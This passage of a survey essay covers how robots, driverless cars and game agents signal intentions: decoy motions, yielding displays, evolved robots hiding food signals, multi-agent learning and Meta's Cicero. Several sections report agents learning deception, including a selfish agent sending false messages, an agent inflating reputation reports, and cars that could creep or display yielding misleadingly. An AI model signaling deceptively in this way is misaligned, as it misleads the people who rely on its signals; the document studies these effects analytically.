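When the robot could pass through an area that only the friend saw, its intention became clearer to the friend and less clear to the opponent. When one observer's view lay entirely within the other's, the decoy made the robot's intention less clear to both, by nearly the same amount. The planner's selectivity therefore comes from differences in what the observers can see. Two observers with the same view and the same expectations will draw the same conclusion from a path, whatever weights the planner gives them. To tell the friend more in that case, the robot would need to use something that only the friend knows, such as an agreed code.

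These observers are formulas that apply the same rule every time. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that a person may learn to recognise a repeated decoy movement, and suggest that a robot would then have to vary its decoys. Decoys could also reduce people's trust in the movements of robots that don't use them.

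## Cars that must show a pedestrian they will yield

A car approaching a crossing has to stay in its lane whether it will stop or drive on, so it has less room than a robot arm to show its intention by changing its path. It can also slow down, light up a display or make a sound. How much each helps depends on what pedestrians pay attention to.

### What pedestrians watch

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 701 encounters, recorded at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time. No driver honked, and two flashed their lights. About 4 per cent of drivers and 6 per cent of pedestrians made a hand gesture, but 89 per cent of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. When the researchers questioned 144 pedestrians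 afterwards, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They had relied more on cues from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance.

Drivers rarely gesture to pedestrians, and some researchers conclude that a driverless car therefore has little human signaling to replace. But the low average may hide the situations where gestures matter. Lee and colleagues watched roads with speed limits of about 50 km/h, and they expect more gestures on slower streets and in deadlocks. They also stopped recording eye contact because observers couldn't reliably tell when it happened. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) looked only at cases where a driver yielded. They found that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than where rules settled who went first. Drivers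 gestured to sort out the right of way, while pedestrians mostly gestured to say thank you.

Lee and Domeyer summarise 15 recent studies in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*. In one, Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues, including movement, gaze and waving, in 60 per cent of encounters. Explicit signals such as waving became more frequent as the two got closer.

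Pedestrians also have prior expectations about what cars will do. Tzigieras (2025) modelled how strongly people believe that an approaching car will stop. A model based only on the car's motion matched average beliefs fairly well, but did poorly when the car held a constant speed. Tzigieras suggests that people judge a distant car by what drivers usually do, and a nearby one by its braking.

### The car that edges backwards

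A planner that accounts for how people will respond can produce a yielding movement that nobody programmed. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car with a learned model of a human driver. In one scenario, the car received a reward for getting that driver to cross an intersection first. It backed up slightly, and the modelled driver went ahead.

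The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

Here *x* is the current positions and speeds of the two cars, *u<sub>R</sub>* is the robot car's next few actions and *u<sub>H</sub>* the human's, and *R<sub>R</sub>* and *R<sub>H</sub>* are their rewards. It works as follows:

1. Before the drive, the researchers estimate *R<sub>H</sub>* from recorded driving. They write it as a weighted sum of features of the situation and look for the weights under which the recorded driving makes most sense, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.
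2. The planner considers a short sequence of actions for the robot car and works out the human's best response to it.
3. It scores the combined result by the robot's own reward and adjusts the sequence until the score stops improving.
4. The car carries out only the first action, looks again and repeats the calculation.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the car backs up. Suppose the other driver goes first with a probability of 0.27 if the car stays put, 0.50 if it reverses one metre and 0.73 if it reverses two. The car gains 10 points if the driver goes first and loses the square of the distance it reverses. Its expected reward is 2.7 for staying put, 4.0 for one metre and 3.3 for two, and the best distance is about 1.2 metres. If the model predicted that the driver would ignore the movement, reversing would only lose points and the car would stay put.

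So the car reverses because of its effect on somebody else, which is half of what makes an act a signal. It is less clear whether the movement informs anybody. In step 2, the modelled driver responds to the robot's whole planned sequence as if it were already known, so the driver has nothing to infer. The modelled driver goes first because the other car will be farther away, whereas a real driver might take the reversing as an offer to let them go first. An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by having a car reverse a little when it is already well clear of the intersection. The extra room would be useless, so if people still set off sooner, they would be reading the movement as a signal.

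In the user study, people drove the human car in a simulator, and the results suggest that the planner could produce the intended changes. The study did not test pedestrians. *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, by Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, takes a related approach to pedestrians. Its planner treats intent as a hidden variable and chooses actions that partly express it, for cases such as a vehicle and a pedestrian arriving at the same moment.

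This method depends on its model of the human. If drivers think a reversing car is parking, they may wait for it to finish, and backing up will have achieved nothing. A later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, treats people as only roughly optimal and lets the car update its estimate of a particular driver as it watches them. The method also treats the car as the leader and the human as the follower, according to *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. If two cars both plan as leaders, each expecting the other to adapt, they could get stuck.

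Three robotaxis got stuck when they met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, in October 2026. A Tesla Cybercab tried to back up to make room, but a Waymo kept inching forward and a Zoox was also in the way, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which relays the account of the person who filmed them. Nothing suggests that the Cybercab used a planner like Sadigh's, but it did give the others room, and they either didn't recognise that it was yielding or couldn't use the space. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) points out that developers trained these cars to cope with human drivers, and now the cars are meeting each other.

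### Braking early enough to be noticed

A car can show a pedestrian that it will yield by braking sooner or harder than it needs to, much as an arm can signal its intention by exaggerating its reach. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 60 metres from a crossing when its software decides to yield. It can wait until 30 metres remain and then brake at 3.2 metres per second squared, brake evenly all the way, or brake at 3.2 for two seconds and gently after that.

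| Braking | Speed after 2 seconds | Distance left after 2 seconds | Time until the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 50 km/h | 32 m | 6.5 s |
| Even | 38 km/h | 35 m | 8.6 s |
| Hard at first | 27 km/h | 39 m | 12.4 s |

After two seconds, the late-braking car looks exactly like one that isn't going to stop. It reaches the crossing first but may still be the last to get past it. If a pedestrian steps out once the car has slowed to 40 km/h and takes five seconds to cross, they will be across after 8.0 seconds with late braking and 5.9 seconds with hard early braking. When the pedestrian is across, the late-braking car will have been standing still for a second and a half. The early-braking car will still be rolling at 17 km/h, 15 metres short of the crossing, and can speed up again without having stopped.

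Lee and colleagues found that where drivers had priority, an average of 25 per cent slowed for pedestrians and only 17 per cent stopped. They suggest that an automated car could often just slow down too.

Reinforcement learning could produce early braking, but only if the simulated pedestrians wait until a car has visibly slowed. Those on the Tartu map followed fixed paths instead. Imitation learning would copy whatever early braking the recorded drivers did, along with other habits that passengers never notice. In a study by Yang and colleagues that Lee and Domeyer summarise, drivers in a simulator drifted towards a pedestrian when they were going to yield and away when they weren't, a cue that is missing when a policy keeps the car exactly in the middle of its lane.

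The movement also has to be large enough to see. In another of these studies, Mohammad and colleagues had an automated car slow very briefly to show its intention to drivers deciding whether to overtake. This had no effect on which gaps the drivers accepted or how fast they responded, perhaps because they couldn't perceive the slowing in the simulator.

The best argument for giving cars an additional signal is that even obvious braking can be ambiguous. At the Leeds intersection, 30 per cent of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian under observation, but 58 per cent slowed for other traffic. A pedestrian who thinks a car is yielding when it has slowed for a queue ahead may step out and find that the queue has cleared. Pagliarani and colleagues note that hesitation by a robot may likewise reflect caution, yielding, a change of plan or a failure.

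### Roof displays, chirps and their triggers

In 2023 Waymo began using the LED displays on its cars' roof domes to show that the cars are yielding. Pedestrians in front see shifting grey and white rectangles, and drivers behind see a yellow pedestrian symbol, according to *How will driverless cars 'talk' to pedestrians?* (2023). The rear symbol may be more useful, since a driver who can't see why a car has stopped may pull out around it and hit the person crossing. Waymo had studied such signals since 2019. Its product manager Orlee Smith said the hardest part was to avoid seeming to give people orders. Smith also said the display would be "a learned signal" that nobody would understand at first sight.

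Waymo has not published what triggers the symbols. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), an early patent that Waymo holds, describes a rule like those rule-based cars use for indicators. The car detects somebody who is about to cross, its computer decides whether to stop, slow down or yield, and a sign, light or speaker then announces that decision. A later Waymo patent, *External facing communications for autonomous vehicles* (Moon, Nemec and colleagues, 2022), describes a car that chooses what to display based on its distance from its destination or its passenger. In both designs, the message depends on something the software has already worked out. But a patent doesn't prove what a company's cars do, as TIME noted when it reported on Google's.

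A rule like Google's needs an explicit decision to yield as its input. If a learned planner outputs only a path and a speed, an engineer has to define yielding in those terms, for instance as a plan to stop short of a crossing with a person nearby. The planner may output the same plan when the car is stopping to drop off a passenger, and the display would then give the wrong reason for the stop.

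Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, relies more on sound than light. Its vehicle has 32 speakers that can aim sound in a specific direction (Axios, *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars*, 2021). A Zoox director told Wessling (2023), in *Inside Zoox's upgraded robotaxi test fleet*, that the company uses sound more because it works by day and night, and that a chirp can catch a distracted pedestrian's attention without the annoyance of a horn. Zhu (2023), speaking to lighting engineers in *The Crucial Role of Lighting in Sensing, Perception, and Communication*, gave the example of a vehicle that uses sound to tell cyclists or pedestrians that it will yield as it merges into a bike lane. In June 2026 Zoox added a door speaker, a microphone and two-way audio, partly for talking to other road users (The Next Web, *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch*, 2026).

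Zoox has not published what triggers these sounds either. Jalopnik describes another Zoox sound, an "arresting phaser", that warns people when the vehicle is moving towards them, so a stranger who hears an unfamiliar noise has to work out whether it means "go" or "get back". Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal both for "I am giving way" and for "I will start moving".

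Such confusion will probably last as long as each company designs its own signals. Waymo has said it supports a common standard, and Ford said in 2021 that it was leading work on one. Motional, another robotaxi developer, draws on research into robots that express their intentions clearly, including through how they move. Outsiders in the United States have little means of checking any of this. There are no federal performance standards for driverless cars, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

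### When the display and the motion disagree

A display showing that a car is yielding makes people cross sooner. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues, summarised by Lee and Domeyer, participants met large and small automated vehicles with no display, a static display showing only that the vehicle was automated, or a dynamic display that also showed it was yielding. They started to cross earliest with the dynamic display, and also trusted it most and felt safest.

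The researchers then paired the dynamic display with vehicles that did not yield, and three of the 31 participants crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when a vehicle that didn't yield had a static display or none. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent, but even the low end would matter on a real street. If a fleet showed the symbol a million times and one display in 10,000 was false, those rates would mean between two and 26 people stepping in front of a moving car.

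Most participants evidently trusted the car's motion over its display, or at least waited to see what the car would do. That caution may wear off, because people who have seen a symbol be correct hundreds of times have less reason to check the car's speed. A display that is nearly always right could therefore do more harm on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

A signal can also be badly timed. Gwak and colleagues tested a display that identified a convoy of automated trucks to drivers on a motorway. When the display came on just as the merging lane began, drivers found the trucks harder to avoid and changed lanes more abruptly. When it came on 300 metres earlier, they found the trucks easier to avoid.

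International guidance from 2025 leaves open whether cars need displays to signal their intentions to pedestrians. According to Lee and Domeyer, it recommends that any display match the vehicle's motion, use at most about three messages and never advise people what to do, since no car can account for everything around it. For example, a car can truthfully show that it is yielding, but telling a pedestrian to cross could put them in the path of a motorbike coming up on the car's far side.

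Keeping the display consistent with the car's motion is hard when the planner revises its plan several times a second. An engineer could require the car to stay put once the display is on, until the person has crossed or turned away. The display would then commit the car to waiting, unlike a turn signal, which does little to bind the driver. The car would sometimes wait for people who never cross, but this is a modest drawback. Leaving the display to reinforcement learning would be riskier. If simulated pedestrians hurried whenever they saw the symbol, a policy could learn to save time by showing it before the car was certain to stop.

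### Would people exploit a car that always yields?

If everyone knows that a car will always stop, people can walk out in front of it whenever they like. Suppose someone regards being hit as 10,000 times as bad as having to wait. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. Few pedestrians would trust an unknown human driver that much. At the Munich site where people crossed away from any marked crossing, Lee and colleagues observed 25 pedestrians, and no driver slowed for any of them. A fleet of very reliable cars would remove the risk that keeps people on the kerb, so those cars might hardly move in a busy street.

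Much of the research on signals can fairly be criticised for assuming that everybody wants the same outcome. Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling make this criticism of existing models in *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, and instead treat the exchange between road users as a non-cooperative game.

Some people do test the cars. Someone tested a Cybercab in September 2026, within days of its opening to the public in Austin, and Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) advised readers against jumping in front of it. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people doing the same, some late at night and probably drunk. These videos show that it happens but not how often. Waymo alone was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week by June 2026, so even a steady supply of such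 videos could come from a tiny share of trips.

Experiments give the objection limited support. Several researchers have used a car with a hidden driver, so that it appears to drive itself. Harkin and colleagues found that people started crossing sooner in front of such a car than an ordinary one, as the objection predicts, but also turned to look at it more often. Only 18.7 per cent identified it as automated. In a similar study by Berge and colleagues, 30 per cent of cyclists noticed unprompted that the car seemed to have no driver. People can't exploit an automated car if they don't recognise it as one, but a Zoox is easy to recognise because it has no driver's seat and no front or back.

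People in Lau's experiment knew from the static display that the vehicle was automated, yet none crossed unsafely when it failed to yield. But they had no appointment to get to and had not spent months learning that such vehicles always stop. The ten studies of automated vehicles in Lee and Domeyer's collection could not show what people learn over months, because they all used simulators, virtual reality, pictures or hidden drivers.

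One reply to the objection is that a car can always stop for someone in its path without slowing for everyone who stands at the kerb. Human drivers make this distinction all the time. Doing so reduces delays from people who are just waiting, but not from people who have worked out that the car will stop if they step into the road.

A policy can also make the car look more determined than it is, for example by creeping forward while people hesitate. It could learn this without anyone intending it to, if it was rewarded for progress and trained with simulated pedestrians who backed away from moving cars. The creeping would be deceptive if the car was about to give way. Like a robot arm's decoy movements, it could stop working once pedestrians recognised it, and could make them less likely to believe the car's honest movements.

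## Evolved robots whose lights gave away the food

A driver who signals for a parking space also tells other drivers that the space is free. When agents compete for the same thing, a truthful signal can put the sender at a disadvantage, and training may then remove the signal. Researchers in Lausanne observed this in small robots that evolved over hundreds of generations.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide. Each robot could drive, see in all directions and switch on a ring of blue light. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only after driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. A robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds it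 spent at the food and lost a point for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Switching on the light carried no penalty, but the food had room for only eight robots, which sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs showed whether the robot had found food or poison, and how much red and blue it saw in each of four directions. Its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the light on or off. The robot's artificial genome contained the network's 30 connection weights. These were random at first, so the lights had no meaning.

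The robots did not learn during their lives. In each of 500 generations, a program selected a fifth of the 1,000 genomes, recombined and slightly mutated them, and built the next 1,000 robots from the results. The researchers then loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which behaved as the simulated robots had.

### Clones and strangers

The experiment had four treatments, each repeated 20 times. Each group contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the program selected either the best individuals or all members of the best groups. The last column of the table compares each treatment with groups whose lights the researchers disabled.

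| Group members | Selection of | Use of the light | Effect of having lights on the group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food in all runs | Lower |

Truthful signals evolved in the first three treatments. A robot that helped its clones helped copies of its own genome, and under group selection a robot's genome survived only if its group did well. In the fourth treatment, a robot gained nothing by helping its competitors.

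Cloned robots under group selection moved towards blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and away from it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Groups that marked food averaged 259.6 points, compared with 197.0 for groups that marked poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest that a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and that others can see its light even when feeding robots block the red glow.

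No run in this treatment switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations, although one code was clearly better. A robot that changed only how it signalled, or only how it responded, would have disrupted the system the others relied on. In the other two truthful treatments, robots that marked poison did so only 18 or 24 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in this one. Four of those runs later switched to marking food, so a weakly established convention seems easier to replace.

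In the fourth treatment, the robots lit up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they still tended to approach blue light. To test for this, Floreano and colleagues placed each robot half a metre from a stationary robot with its light on and checked whether it had moved closer after ten time steps. They suggest that the attraction dated from early generations, when robots lit up at random and a cluster of lights usually meant that robots were feeding there.

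The researchers call the lights far from food deceptive, which is right if the robots gained by luring competitors away. But the robots may have only concealed the food by no longer lighting up there, while keeping some of their old random lighting elsewhere without benefiting from it. Disabling only the lights far from the food and checking whether the robots then fed less would separate the two explanations.

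### How the cue appeared and faded

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the fourth treatment generation by generation. They also ran a version in which every robot's light was on at random half the time and could not evolve. The main steps were:

1. At first, robots drove and lit up at random, so the lights said nothing about the food.
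2. Robots evolved to find the food and stay there, and their lights gathered with them. In the version with random lights, the area near the food was significantly bluer than the rest of the arena in every generation after the second.
3. Robots that drove towards blue light found food sooner. In the same version, robots were significantly attracted to blue after generation 9.
4. Where lighting could evolve, the information in the lights peaked at generation 16. Robots that attracted fewer competitors did better, and lighting declined, most of all near the food.
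5. The information fell sharply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.
6. Attraction to blue light rose until about generation 36 and then fell until about generation 200.

In step 2, the blue light at the food was only a cue. Once other robots began to use it, emitting it became a disadvantage. Attraction to the light peaked about 20 generations after the light was most informative about the food, so for a time robots were becoming more attracted to a light that was becoming less useful.

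To measure the information, the researchers divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by how much blue they contained. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter with rank *k*, the information is

$$I=\frac{\log 4+\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\log p_k}{\log 4}$$

This measure is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter of the same rank. The peak was about 0.12. A robot would get that much information if, for example, the food were in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and equally likely to be in each of the other three.

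### Why the robots never hid the food completely

The information never fell to zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light through generation 500. On a scale from −1 to 1, attraction averaged 0.06 after generation 36, compared with 0.2 when the lights stayed random.

The robots' lights still revealed the food partly because feeding robots crowd together. In the last generations, robots near the food lit up about 12 per cent of the time. If five robots do this at the food, which takes up 2.4 per cent of the arena, while five others light up half the time elsewhere, the food area still gives off about ten times as much light per unit of area as the rest.

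Mitri and colleagues' main explanation is that concealment weakens the pressure that produces it. If blue light says little about the food, fewer robots follow it, and a robot that lights up while feeding loses less. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of robots that light up at the food, *r* how strongly others respond to the light, and *s* the cost of being followed. Selection then changes *q* at the rate

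$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-s\,r\,q(1-q)$$

If the response stays at its initial strength, *r* = 1, *q* takes 4.6/*s* to fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. If the response weakens in proportion to *q*, so that *r* = 2*q*, the same fall takes 51/*s*, about 11 times as long. Meanwhile, mutations keep producing robots that light up at the food, eventually as fast as selection removes them.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not overwhelming. Selection against lighting near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation requires, but the correlation was significant in only 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth after generation 250. Lighting near food fell from 12 to 8 per cent, but the information the lights gave about the food did not change significantly. The robots had become better at finding food and staying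 there, and the denser crowd made up for the reduced lighting.

Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light. A bystander could therefore infer little about any one robot from the population average.

### What kept the lights truthful

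In a later experiment, reported in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller evolved groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, from all unrelated to all clones, with 30 runs at each level. They always selected the best individuals. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights showed where the food was, and the higher they scored.

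The experiment also included robots that could light up but could not see blue light. In groups of unrelated robots, the lights of these blind robots were significantly more informative than those of robots that could see them. Revealing the food did a robot no harm when its competitors could not see the light, so selection worked against the cue only when they could act on it.

How often a robot lit up was a poor guide to how reliable its light was. Groups that lit up more scored higher among clones but lower among unrelated robots, and there was no consistent relation at intermediate levels of relatedness. Tesla's count of turn signals per thousand miles has the same weakness. The robots' results were similar when the researchers deducted a small amount from their scores for each moment of light, so the lack of a penalty for lighting up was not the cause.

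Signals can also disappear when interests are fully shared, if the receiver doesn't need them. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of identical robots that shared a score for time spent at food. Each could send a one-bit signal whose direction the other could detect. When the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food, signalling fell to zero by generation 90, although it did not reduce their score. This result comes from a single run.

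Without the compass, three runs in a small arena produced three strategies with about equal scores. One pair signalled at the food, another signalled almost constantly when away from it, so that each robot could locate the other, and the third did not signal. The same strategies appeared in three further runs in a larger arena, but they no longer performed equally well. The pair that signalled at the food spent 55 per cent of its time there, compared with 39 per cent for the silent pair and 23 per cent for the pair that signalled away from it.

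### From evolution to reinforcement learning

Evolution copies whole genomes, while gradient-based reinforcement learning adjusts one policy according to the actions it tries. The same feedback should slow concealment even more under reinforcement learning, because a policy that rarely lights up has few chances to learn that lighting up reduces its reward. In the growth equation that Reflection AI used for a language model, this adds a factor of *q*(1 − *q*). With that factor, the fall from 50 to 1 per cent takes about 24 times as long if the readers lose interest than if they don't, compared with 11 times as long without it.

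Reinforcement learning has reproduced the first half of the robots' history, in which agents learn to follow successful competitors. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) trained simulated foragers, rewarding each only for its own finds. The foragers could not see targets, but they could see whether a neighbour had recently found one. If a target stayed available to others, foragers that could see far enough learned to wander until they saw a successful neighbour, then head straight for it.

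When one forager's find emptied the target for everyone, following a neighbour helped only from far enough away that the target might have refilled by the time the follower arrived. The simulator marked successful foragers automatically and they could not remove the mark, so this experiment could not show whether they would have learned to hide it.

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave one agent control over what it revealed. They trained a team to share information, then replaced one member with an agent that earned reward only for itself. The other agents' policies stayed fixed. In two of the three tasks, agents earned reward for being first to visit parts of a grid. In the third, they had to reach their own goals without getting in one another's way. The table gives the selfish agent's average reward.

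| Task | Without messages | With messages | With messages, after the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the whole grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Visit one half of the grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reach a goal | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

The selfish agent sent false information about where it had been, although its reward included no term for lying. Its teammates' messages stayed truthful. When agents did not compete for the same cells, the ability to send messages did not affect rewards. After the team retrained with the selfish agent present, the selfish agent's messages no longer helped it, and the team's rewards recovered.

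This is the best evidence that gradient-based training can produce misleading messages between competitors, but the selfish agent had an unusual advantage. As in DIAL, gradients passed from its teammates' actions back to its own messages during training. A car can't get such gradients from human drivers. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained the two sides in turn, whereas the robots' lights and responses evolved together.

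*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that standard learning algorithms can produce communication between partly competing agents, in proportion to how much they cooperate. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, give an example of such partial conflict, in which a professor recommends students to a recruiter. The professor gains whenever a student gets the job. The recruiter gains from hiring a strong student and loses the same amount from hiring a weak one, and only a third of the students are strong.

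By trial and error, the simulated professor learned to recommend every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones. A recommended student then had a 53 per cent chance of being strong, just enough to make hiring worthwhile. The professor also often used the reverse code, in which not being recommended was the good sign. In both cases the signal stayed partly truthful because the recruiter would otherwise have ignored it. But the recruiter knew the professor's policy in advance, whereas a driver rarely knows how often a particular car signals falsely.

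Agents can learn to report honestly when those who read their reports judge more carefully. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), an agent reported on the reputations of others. When the others took its reports at face value, it learned to give everyone the highest rating, because its partners then cooperated more. Its reports became nearly truthful when the others followed stricter rules for judging one another.

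Competition can make a signal false while keeping it readable to outsiders, because a deceiver has to use a code its readers already know. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025), competing agents learned to draw convincing copies of images that already had a meaning for their readers. When the agents began to cooperate after 300 rounds of training, their drawings drifted into abstract symbols, since partners can invent a new code.

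### Competing for a gap in traffic

None of these experiments had people interpreting the lights. The robots also competed for a single resource, and they faced no fine or loss of reputation for a misleading light. On the road, a turn signal often helps both drivers, since neither wants a collision. But if simulated drivers close the gap whenever a car signals a lane change, signalling delays the car, and a policy rewarded for quick progress will learn to signal late or not at all.

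Concealment could go further in such a car than it did in the robots. The robots' lights continued to carry some information because other robots stopped following the lights, which removed most of the reason to hide. Human drivers learn what turn signals mean from millions of other cars, so they would keep responding to those signals even if one company's cars signalled less. The pressure on those cars to hide their intentions would hardly weaken, as in the simple model with a constant response. Traffic law and a direct reward for correct signalling, neither of which the robots had, could offset that pressure.

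## Diplomacy agents that tell other players their plans

In the board game Diplomacy, players can tell one another exactly which moves they will make, and then make different ones. Researchers can compare the messages with the moves, so the game is a good test of whether agents tell the truth about their plans.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, 18 of which are enough to win. Each turn, the players negotiate freely in private, two at a time, then simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets. A unit can support another unit's move, even if the other unit belongs to a different player, and a move usually fails against equal resistance. Players therefore need allies to advance, although only one player can win outright. Promises are not binding, so a player may attack a neighbour they promised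 to support.

### What talk is worth when it binds nobody

Such free, non-binding messages are cheap talk, much like turn signals. If sender and receiver want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, talk is worth no more to either of them than babbling, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when their interests are partly aligned, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges widen as those interests diverge.

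Suppose a driver needs a gap in the next lane and can tell the driver there how urgent the need is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second driver wants to make room equal to the urgency, while the first always wants 0.1 more. Each driver's loss grows with the square of the difference between the room made and the room that driver wanted. If the second driver believed exact figures, the first would always overstate the urgency by 0.1, so the second couldn't keep believing them.

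At most two messages can be believable: "below 0.3", for which the second driver makes 0.15 of room, and "above 0.3", for which they make 0.65. A driver whose urgency is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4 of room, which is halfway between the two responses, so no driver gains by lying. Up to seven messages could be believable if the first driver wanted only 0.01 more room than their urgency, but no message could carry any information if they wanted 0.25 more.

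A promise about one's own next move raises a slightly different problem, because the sender can still decide whether to make it true. Suppose a player gains 2 by trusting a promise that the other side keeps, loses 4 by trusting one that it breaks, and gets 0 by ignoring it. If the other side keeps a share *p* of its promises, trusting is worth

$$2p-4(1-p)=6p-4$$

on average. Trust therefore pays only if the other side keeps more than two promises in three. A player known to break slightly fewer than a third of its promises could still expect people to believe it, much as the simulated professor could recommend many weak students before the recruiter stopped listening.

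In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether learning agents use cheap talk when their interests differ. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew how much the other valued each kind. They took turns making offers until one accepted the other's offer. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. In some runs they could also exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. In some of those runs they couldn't see each other's offers, so the symbols were their only clue to what they were accepting.

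Self-interested agents earned reward only for their own items, while prosocial agents shared the total. The table gives their joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| Agents | No communication | Free messages only | Free messages and visible offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and in effect one of them, chosen at random, got everything each time. They did better when they could see each other's offers, which bind the sender once the other side accepts. The prosocial agents did very well even without communicating, and non-binding messages closed most of the remaining gap to the best possible score.

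Apart from their divergent interests, the self-interested agents may also have failed because neither side had a reason to start using a channel that the other ignored, as in the game with a lead car and a lamp. But prosocial agents started with the same unused channel and learned to use it, so their shared reward must have made much of the difference. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions a 2019 study in which plain cheap talk also failed among self-interested agents.

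Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would help. Their agents had no memory of earlier games, so an agent that misled its partner faced no consequences.

### How Cicero ties its words to its plan

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta that learned English from people and so didn't have to invent a language. Meta trained its language model on 40,408 online games containing nearly 13 million messages between players. A separate planner chooses the moves. It learned partly by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, like the driving policies anchored to human data. An earlier agent trained without such a penalty did poorly among several human players because it didn't share their norms.

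For each message, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. The planner predicts every other player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's best response.
2. From the moves that the recipient of the message might plausibly make, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes a message to fit these two sets of moves, which the researchers call the intent.
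4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's prospects.
5. The planner repeats its calculation after every message that Cicero sends or receives. When negotiation ends, Cicero plays the latest result.

Cicero's language model learned how to put a plan into words, but engineers decided that the plan should be Cicero's real one. This restores the link that a rule-based car has between its chosen manoeuvre and its indicator.

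People in the recorded games sometimes lied, so training the model on messages paired with their senders' later moves would have taught it to write "I'll support you" when the plan was to attack. The researchers instead trained another model to infer which moves a message implied. They first removed the 5 per cent of turns that most resembled lies, judged by how likely the recipient was to complain afterwards with a phrase such as "you lied to me last turn". They also added invented messages in which both sides confirmed the agreement. In a small test, the inferred moves matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

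Cicero's messages usually match its plan, but not always. Experts judged 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version that saw the board but not the plan. In another test, Cicero's filter for contradictions caught 65 per cent of them. If the two tests are comparable, about 3 per cent of the messages that passed the filter still contradicted the plan.

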